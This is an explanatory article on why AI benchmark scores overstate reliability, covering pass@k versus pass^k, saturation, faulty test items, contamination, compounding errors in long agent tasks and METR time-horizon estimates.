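# Why benchmark scores overstate real-world reliability

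## What is a benchmark score, and how does it differ from reliability?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark score is an average over those items, normally a percentage. AI companies publish dozens of scores when they release a model, and the people deciding whether to use it often have little else to go on. Those people usually want to know how reliable the system is. Reliability means how consistently a system does a task across repeats and ordinary variations, and how foreseeable and limited its failures are. A benchmark score is relevant to reliability but measures something narrower.

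Fortune (2026) covered one such release on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, contains about forty results. Four of them come from very different kinds of work:

| Benchmark | What it asks of a model | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 98% |
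| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and the goal of unfamiliar turn-based games, without instructions | 99.9% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks | 100% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out long everyday and professional tasks on a desktop computer | 72.6% |

OpenAI rounded the mathematics figure up from 97.6%. It also wrote that Astra "saturates" the first three benchmarks in the table, meaning that the best models now score too high for these tests to separate them.

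### How a score is made

Benchmark authors choose tasks that they can set up on a test machine and mark without argument. They can't draw tasks at random from all office work, because no list of it exists. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, sorts the benchmark's problems into tiers by difficulty, and according to The Decoder, Tier 4 is the hardest. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, including one, quoted on the leaderboard site Steel.dev, to submit a reimbursement claim in an expenses system. A tester may then leave some tasks out. For example, OpenAI's 72.6% score covers only the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that run without internet access.

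A language model on its own takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot click on anything. A harness, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that presents the task, passes on the model's requests to use tools, and controls what information the model keeps from one step to the next. Tools are the programs that the harness makes available, such as a web browser or a way to run code. For the reimbursement claim, a harness might send the model the instruction and a picture of the screen. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a certain point. The harness performs the click and sends back a new picture. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit, which on OSWorld 2.0 is 500 steps by default. A model that works through a series of actions like this is called an agent.

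The tester also chooses the settings for each call to the model's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Because of that chance, a model can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, with nothing changed in between. An output limit caps the length of the reply. Reasoning effort sets how much the model works through a problem before it answers. For each test, OpenAI published the highest score Astra reached at any effort level.

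Benchmarks also differ in how they are marked, more than a column of percentages suggests. A mathematics problem with one definite answer is easy to mark. For ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the testers also count the model's actions and compare them with the number a typical human player needed. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, another language model does the grading. On OSWorld 2.0, a program compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. The partial score is the share of checkpoints the agent passed. Under the stricter binary rule, a task counts only if the agent passed every checkpoint. Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and got 68.3% under the partial rule and 31.4% under the binary one. OpenAI's 72.6% is a partial score, so it does not mean that Astra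 finished 72.6% of its tasks.

What remains is the averaging. The usual figure is pass@1, the average share of items that a model solves in a single attempt. If a test has N items, and the model makes n attempts at each and succeeds cᵢ times on item i, then

pass@1 = (c₁/n + c₂/n + … + c_N/n) / N

With one attempt per item, the benchmark score is the number of items solved divided by the number of items. Averaging over more attempts gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity, but not all companies report their results that way. On Steel.dev's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic's 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 is a first-attempt average over five runs, while Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs, which tends to be higher than the score from a typical run.

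The protocol is everything the tester fixes about how the test runs: the prompt, harness, tools, settings, number of attempts, limits and marking. Some of it is easy to overlook. For FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a standing instruction to avoid needless test files and unrelated clean-up. OpenAI ran ExploitBench with Astra's production safeguards switched off, but the version it sold refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. The 100% score therefore comes from a system that ordinary customers could not use at launch.

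Differences in protocol also make it hard to tell whether any newer model has beaten GPT-6 Astra's four scores. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gave its score on FrontierCode 2.0 as 49.1%, against 42.8% for Astra. OpenAI had released Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November. It scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a composite index of several tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But three of GPT-6 Astra's launch scores leave newer models little or no room to improve, with 2.4 points left on FrontierMath Tier 4, 0.1 points on ARC-AGI-3, and none on ExploitBench.

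Higher scores are still possible on OSWorld 2.0, and in late November Steel.dev listed two results above Astra's. One was 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released before Astra came out, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. The other was 73.0% for an agent from Simular, another co-author of the benchmark. A 0.4-point lead means very little when two companies each tested their own product. The leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

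### Capability and reliability

A model's capability is what it can do at least sometimes, under favourable conditions. Benchmarks are quite good at detecting this. If a model gives the right answer to a problem whose answer nobody could guess or look up, it can solve that problem, even if it fails on the next attempt.

OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, where a model has to reconstruct a program's logic without seeing its source code, show the difference between capability and single-attempt performance. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is its pass@4 score, where pass@k is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. So about 11 in every hundred tasks were within Astra's capability, but it did not solve them in a single attempt. The extra attempts help in practice only if the user can recognise the right answer among the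 four. Otherwise, the user gets a success rate of about 88%.

Even pass@1 leaves out much of what people mean by reliability, because it is an average. Imagine two agents that file expense claims, each with a pass@1 of 90% on a benchmark of 100 different claims. Agent A handles 90 of the claims correctly every time and gets the other ten wrong every time. Agent B has a one in ten chance of getting any given claim wrong. An office that used Agent A could learn which ten types of claim to leave to a human clerk, and would then see hardly any errors on claims of those 100 types. If it used Agent B, it would have to keep checking every claim.

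The score also doesn't depend on how the agent fails. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a claim the agent leaves unfinished and a claim it pays to the wrong person both score zero, even though the unfinished one takes someone only a few minutes to fix.

### Four steps from a score to trust

Suppose a company reads OpenAI's announcement and wants to use Astra to process its expense claims. It has to assume that Astra's performance in one run will hold in every run, under a different protocol, on other tasks of the kind tested, and perhaps in a different job. The published scores alone do not establish any of this.

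Generalizing from one run to every run assumes that Astra will do what it did in OpenAI's test each time it is given the same task and set-up. To check this, testers have to run each item many times and look at the results item by item, because the overall average would hide the difference between Agent A and Agent B.

The company will not be using OpenAI's set-up. It will reach Astra through ChatGPT or its own software, probably at whatever reasoning effort it can afford, and on machines with an internet connection. OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly from the tested version's because the tools and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) differ. A change of protocol can also raise the score. ARC Prize measured Astra at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. To find out whether its own set-up raises or lowers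 performance, the company would have to test Astra in that set-up, or find a study that varies the relevant part of the protocol and holds the rest constant.

Even if the protocol matches and every run gives the same result, the company's expense claims differ from those in the benchmark. They include receipts in foreign currencies, and the company's expenses system has a different layout. Because the test items are not a random sample of the company's claims, the company can't use routine statistics to infer the model's performance on its claims from the benchmark score. The model may also be contaminated, meaning that its training data included test items or their answers. A contaminated model may do well on the benchmark items and worse on new ones, and repeating the old items will never reveal the difference. The useful evidence here is the model's performance on new items of the same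 kind, preferably written after the model was trained.

The inference readers are most tempted to draw from a headline score is that the model will also do well at a different job. A reader who sees 98% on research-level mathematics may conclude that the model can surely fill in a form. This is understandable, since people who are good at one demanding mental task tend to be good at others, but finding out whether AI models follow the same pattern requires measuring the same models on both kinds of work. An accounts clerk also does more than file claims, such as noticing that a receipt looks forged and knowing whom to ask about it. ARC Prize describes the games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark as closed-ended and deterministic, and does not take them to represent the complexity of the real world.

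Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because a system can pass one and fail another. A pocket calculator gives the same answer every time, on any desk, even to sums its makers never tried, but it can't do other kinds of work, such as filing an expense claim. A model could do respectable work in a hundred different jobs and still fail at each of them one time in twenty. If OpenAI ran OSWorld 2.0 on Astra a thousand times, it would learn a lot about Astra's consistency but nothing about how well Astra handles OpenAI's own expenses system.

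Consistency from run to run matters less to users who can check a model's answers automatically. A mathematician with a proof checker, a program that verifies each line of a formal proof, can let a model fail ninety-nine times and keep the hundredth attempt. The failures hardly matter except for their cost, although it still matters whether the problems in FrontierMath resemble the problem at hand. The company with the expense claims has no such program, so the model's errors end up in the company's payments.

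## What does a near-perfect score show?

A near-perfect score is good evidence that a model has the ability the test requires. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and the hardest ones in FrontierMath would take a researcher in the right field several days. The model has to submit a short program that returns the exact answer, so luck can't explain a score that high. Astra can solve most problems of this kind, at least under a protocol like Epoch AI's, which lets the model run Python code and use up to a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

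The last few percent matter a lot for reliability, though. An office that gives a system 1,000 expense claims a month would have about 30 failures to find at a 97% success rate, and about one at 99.9%. Telling a 97% system from a 99.9% system takes far more test items than Tier 4 or OSWorld 2.0 contains.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a model fails a randomly chosen item with probability p. If the items are independent, the chance that it gets n of them right in a row is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean run very unlikely, so a clean run lets the tester rule out high failure rates. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

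upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Items, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 41 | 7.0% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 108 | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A model that gets 50 out of 50 may still fail about 6% of the time. Its true failure rate could be much lower, even zero, but 50 items are too few to show that. An agent that passed all 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 could still fail one similar task in 37. To support a claim of 99% success, a tester needs 299 straight successes. With one failure, the tester needs 473 items in total.

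Tier 4 has only 43 problems. Epoch AI has published two of them and normally scores models on the other 41. Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41. With one failure in 41, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 11%, so the score is compatible with a true success rate of 89%. A perfect score would only have lowered the bound to 7%.

These bounds hold only for items drawn in the same way as the ones tested. The Tier 4 problems weren't a random sample of all mathematical research, so the 11% applies at best to further problems written by the same kind of author to the same specification. The items also have to be independent. A test set of ten near-copies of each of 30 receipts is closer to 30 items than to 300, and running the same 50 items six times doesn't produce 300 independent items either.

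### Saturation

Once scores are this high, small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better. If two models each have a 2% chance of failing any item on a 100-item test, their scores will differ by two points or more about 43% of the time through chance alone. One might get 97% and the other 99%, and a leaderboard would rank the second one higher. On Tier 4, a single problem is worth 2.4 points.

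Even when a test is saturated, its subject can still have many questions that the best models find hard. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* consists of 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in the proof checker Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, which a reader could not have predicted from the 98% alone.

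Saturation also affects which errors researchers examine. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical life cycle. A benchmark starts out hard, scores climb and level off at around 90–95%, and researchers attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions and move on to a harder benchmark. Developers then have little reason to fix the last few percent, and nobody finds out how many of those errors were real model mistakes.

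### Faulty items

Researchers who blame faulty questions when a model falls just short of a perfect score are often right. If 5% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

Vendrow and colleagues corrected or removed faulty questions in fifteen older benchmarks, covering only part of most of them, to see which model errors remained. They called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 questions sampled from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. One rejected question begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions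 accounted for more than half of the models' apparent errors.

The rest were real errors, some of them on very easy questions. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model got everything right. In one question, stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it" got full of ink. Asked what "it" was, most models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, chose the pen instead of the coffee. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. These were the leading models of January 2025, and current ones may well do better. A score of about 95%, which many people had treated as perfect apart from noise, concealed both bad questions and genuine mistakes.

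Agent benchmarks have more parts that can go wrong. τ-bench (tau-bench), from the company Sierra, simulates a customer who contacts an airline or a shop. The agent has to follow a written company policy and make the right changes in a database. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) corrected 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one of them, the policy allowed compensation for a delay only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. This customer wanted to do neither, yet the answer key required a $150 certificate, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Cuadron and colleagues estimated that faults like this capped airline scores at roughly 70%. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, now carries a warning about the 24 tasks and links to a version with the other 26.

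The corrections even changed which model came first:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. Some of the gain may have come from details that Cuadron and colleagues added to the customers' incomplete instructions, which could have made the tasks easier as well as fairer. Their list of faults isn't definitive either, because a separate review of the same 50 tasks by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found 25 faulty tasks, only 20 of which were on that list. The agents tested in the second review also looked more consistent from run to run without the faulty tasks. Sierra's benchmark now has corrected task sets, released in March 2026 according to systems-analysis.ru's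 *τ-bench*.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Careful checking at the start does not always prevent this. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a reported problem from a real open-source project and asks for a fix, which it checks with tests the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to weed out bad tasks. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, which was for a while the standard measure of programming ability.

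OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used a different name failed.

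That 59.4% comes from tasks chosen because a model struggled with them, so it isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. A model that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the public set was broken. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even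 worse*, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. Some of the hidden tests in SWE-bench Pro were too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, but others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The best model had passed 587 tasks, or 80.3%. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, while others may reflect lucky guesses at unstated requirements, or memorization.

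FrontierMath also had many faulty problems. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June, it had found errors in 42%. It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. These errors had mostly made models look worse than they were, and the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records an earlier correction to a sample problem that was worded incorrectly. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as printed. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. Even a model that did all the mathematics correctly could hardly have come close to that score on the old one.

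### Contamination

Faulty items usually lower a score, while contamination raises it. A model that was trained on a test problem may reproduce a solution it couldn't have worked out, or it may have memorized only a helpful detail.

Faulty tasks can help detect this, because a model that passes an almost impossible task has probably seen information about the solution in training. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the setting in about version 4.1.

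OpenAI then looked for memorized answers more directly. For each task, it had GPT-5 question three other models over up to 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to recall the solution. A separate model judged how much they had revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for certain tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. Such recall proves that a model saw the material, but it doesn't measure how many points the model gained from it.

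Comparing scores on exposed and unexposed items comes closer to measuring the gain. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which predates the corrected version, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it couldn't, the reverse of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring, but with only 20 hidden problems in Tier 4, the comparison could easily miss a modest effect, and GPT-5.4 Pro is an earlier model than Astra.

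A better check uses items newer than the model's training, and OpenAI came close to this with ExploitBench. It acknowledged concerns that models' exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected the results, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the second version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% on the original and 5.5% on the second version.

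Contamination could explain the drop, but so could a harder set of vulnerabilities, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone. Astra does have some real ability, since it also discovered and exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the second test. But whichever explanation is right, 39% is a better starting estimate than 100% for a security team that wants to know how often Astra could exploit a flaw reported this week.

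## Does a model that succeeds once succeed every time?

A model that succeeds once often doesn't succeed every time. In November 2026, researchers at Google published a test of questions that most people would find easy. The best models could handle each group of questions some of the time, but not every time. This inconsistency is hard to see from a pass@1 score.

### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the share of items a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k attempts. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with the customer-service benchmark τ-bench.

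The two imaginary expense-claim agents show how much the measures can differ. Agent A always gets the same 90% of claims right, while Agent B has a 90% chance of getting any claim right each time it tries.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

Agent B's pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it filed every claim eight times, it would get more than half of them wrong at least once. Its pass@8 is almost perfect because a claim counts as failed only if all eight attempts fail, which has a probability of one in 100 million.

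If attempts at the same item are independent, any model with a pass@1 of 90% has a pass^8 between Agent B's 43% and Agent A's 90%. The upper limit holds because a model can't succeed eight times in a row more often than it succeeds once. The lower limit holds because, for the same pass@1, pass^8 is higher when success rates vary between items. For example, a model that always solves half the items and solves the other half 80% of the time also has a pass@1 of 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%. A user who knows only the pass@1 can't tell where in this range the model falls, which could determine whether the product is useful.

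To estimate either measure, a tester runs an item n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimates for that item are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. The tester then averages over all the items. The second formula takes every possible set of k runs out of the n and gives the share of those sets that contain only successes. The first finds the share that contain only failures and subtracts it from one.

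Suppose an agent files one claim correctly in six out of eight runs. There are 70 ways to choose four of the runs, and 15 of them include only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 for this claim is 15/70, or 21%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any four must therefore include a success.

Raising the success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. Suppose a model solves an item half the time, so that its true pass^2 is 25%. If a tester runs the item twice, there is a one in four chance of two successes, for which the method gives 100%, and a one in two chance of a single success, for which it gives 25%. The average estimate is 37.5%. The formula with C gives 100% for two successes and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%.

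A perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence about any one item. Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31% on that item, by the same calculation that gives the upper bound for a perfect score. Testers can estimate a model's average consistency over hundreds of items much more precisely than its reliability on any one of them.

### Humanity's First Exam

Repeating an identical prompt reveals only the inconsistency that comes from chance. Real users also word the same request in different ways, or send a photograph with the objects in different places. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests for both kinds of inconsistency together.

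*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The model gives a single reply without tools, so a faulty harness can't explain its mistakes.

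Kelly and colleagues assembled 500 trial prompts from public lists of model failures, elementary exams and popular social-media posts about new models' silly mistakes, and used them to identify 23 separate skills. They then wrote new seed prompts that each tested one skill, and kept only those that met their "virality criteria": the task was easy to explain, people could solve it with common sense or by looking, and a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

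A seed also had to cause at least one failure among five models, which each attempted it four times in May or June 2026. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. 321 seeds met every condition, and the finished benchmark covers 20 of the 23 skills.

The main measure is family pass^4. To pass a family, a model must solve all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The exponent in pass^k counts attempts, so this should mean sixteen correct answers, four for each variant. The published scores rule out the laxer reading, in which a model answers each variant only once. Under that reading, a model that got 4% of its answers wrong could fail at most 16% of the families, or 18% allowing for rounding, but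 one model with a pass@1 of at least 96% failed 19.5%.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five had pass@1 scores of 96% to 98%. They also scored 100% on family pass@4, meaning that each succeeded at least once in every family. But their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8%, so a typical model in this group failed at least once in about 19 of the 136 families. Those scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, and Faisal identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra. Other models were much less consistent. Across all 18, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

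The 85.8% figure is higher than pass@1 alone would suggest, though it may seem low for such easy questions. If a model had a 97% chance of success on every prompt, it would get sixteen right in a row only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families. This makes them more like Agent A than Agent B, and they should be easier to supervise as a result.

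Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 79 of the 136 families include a picture. According to Rojas, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. More reasoning before the answer helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols, perhaps because the model had already misread the picture. A higher effort setting is therefore unlikely to fix unreliable answers about photographs of receipts.

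Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if a panel model had failed it, so their results aren't everyday failure rates. A filter like this can make failures look far more common than they are. Suppose they had written 1,000 easy prompts. On 950 of them no model ever fails, and on the other 50 every model fails one time in five, so the overall failure rate is 1%. Five models with four attempts each have 20 chances to fail a prompt, so almost all of the 50 would pass the filter and none of the 950 would. A benchmark built from the remaining prompts would show a failure rate of 20%.

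Those numbers are invented, and nobody can calculate the true rate for easy questions from the benchmark. The everyday rate also depends on harder requests, which the benchmark deliberately leaves out. The results do show that leading models have some weak spots on very easy tasks, where they fail on some attempts and succeed on others.

The filter may also have affected the ranking. Four of the five panel models came from Google and Anthropic, so the prompts probably target the weaknesses of those companies' models more than those of OpenAI's. If newer models share some weaknesses with their predecessors, GPT-6.2 Astra had a slight advantage. With only 136 families, its score of 92.4% also has a margin of error of roughly four points.

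### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that files an expense claim has to do many things correctly in a row, such as reading the receipt, finding the right form and entering the amount. If a task has m steps, the agent has the same independent chance p of getting each step right, and any error ruins the whole task, then

chance of completing the task = p^m

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
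|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right would complete 90%. That difference in accuracy would be almost unnoticeable on a saturated benchmark of single questions.

Rojas applies this reasoning to Humanity's First Exam and warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on a single try could fail most multi-step tasks. Under the formula, the chance of completing a task would drop below half at 17 steps for a 96% model and at 35 steps for a 98% model. But the exam uses prompts selected because models fail them, so the success rate on each step of an ordinary office task could be much higher.

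The formula is also too gloomy for another reason: agents can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent types the wrong date into a form, the expenses system may reject it, and the agent can look at the receipt again. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and fix the bug. Suppose the agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and successfully repairs a fraction r of those errors. Then only the remaining errors ruin the task, and

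chance of completing the task = (1 − e(1 − r))^m

An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes 61% of 100-step tasks if it repairs half of its errors, and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Better error checking can therefore raise the completion rate on long tasks as much as a tenfold cut in the number of errors. But repairs take extra steps, and some actions, such as paying the wrong person, are hard to undo even if the agent notices the mistake.

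Errors may not be independent either, which can raise or lower the success rate. If an agent makes most of its errors in a few tasks that confuse it, it will complete more of the other tasks than the formula predicts, just as Agent A has a higher pass^8 than Agent B. But an early mistake can also make later ones more likely, for example when an agent misreads a currency and bases all its later sums on it. Then the per-step success rate from short tests will be too high for long tasks.

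### Time horizons

For these reasons, measuring success on whole tasks of different lengths is safer than multiplying the success rates of single steps. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, does this mainly for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time.

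The length of a task here means how long a human expert takes, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, P, to the human time, t:

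log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b × log(t)

Here a describes how capable the agent is overall, and b describes how quickly its success rate drops as tasks get longer. The horizons are the task lengths at which the success curve crosses 50% and 80%.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a forum comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. So someone who could accept failure half the time could give GPT-5 tasks more than five times as long as someone who could accept only one failure in five. If the same curve held at higher success rates, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

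Requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the tasks a model can handle, but later models may recover some of that length. From 2019 to 2025, the longest 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend. At that pace, a model's successors would take about 17 months to reach at 80% reliability the task length that the model reached at 50%.

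A model can succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass@6 was about two thirds and its pass^6 about one third. Some of the perfect records may have been luck, since an agent that succeeds 80% or 90% of the time has a fair chance of succeeding six times in a row. Still, the pattern lies between Agent A and Agent B, and knowing which third a task belongs to would help a user more than knowing the average.

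Later models could do much longer tasks, but not consistently. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra also reports that METR had 19 software tasks it expected to take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. The 14 are impressive as a measure of what AI could do, but someone who wanted to hand over such a task and leave it unsupervised would care more about the four.

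The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Running the same tasks more often would not solve this, because researchers cannot find the task length at which an agent starts to fail if it succeeds on nearly all of them.

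The human times are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR counts only successful human attempts, and accounting for failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so the published figures may understate what the models can do. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

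The shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in METR's fitting method lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within this range, where a slightly different success rate could change the horizon a lot, so it is better to treat it as "somewhere under half an hour" than as a precise limit.

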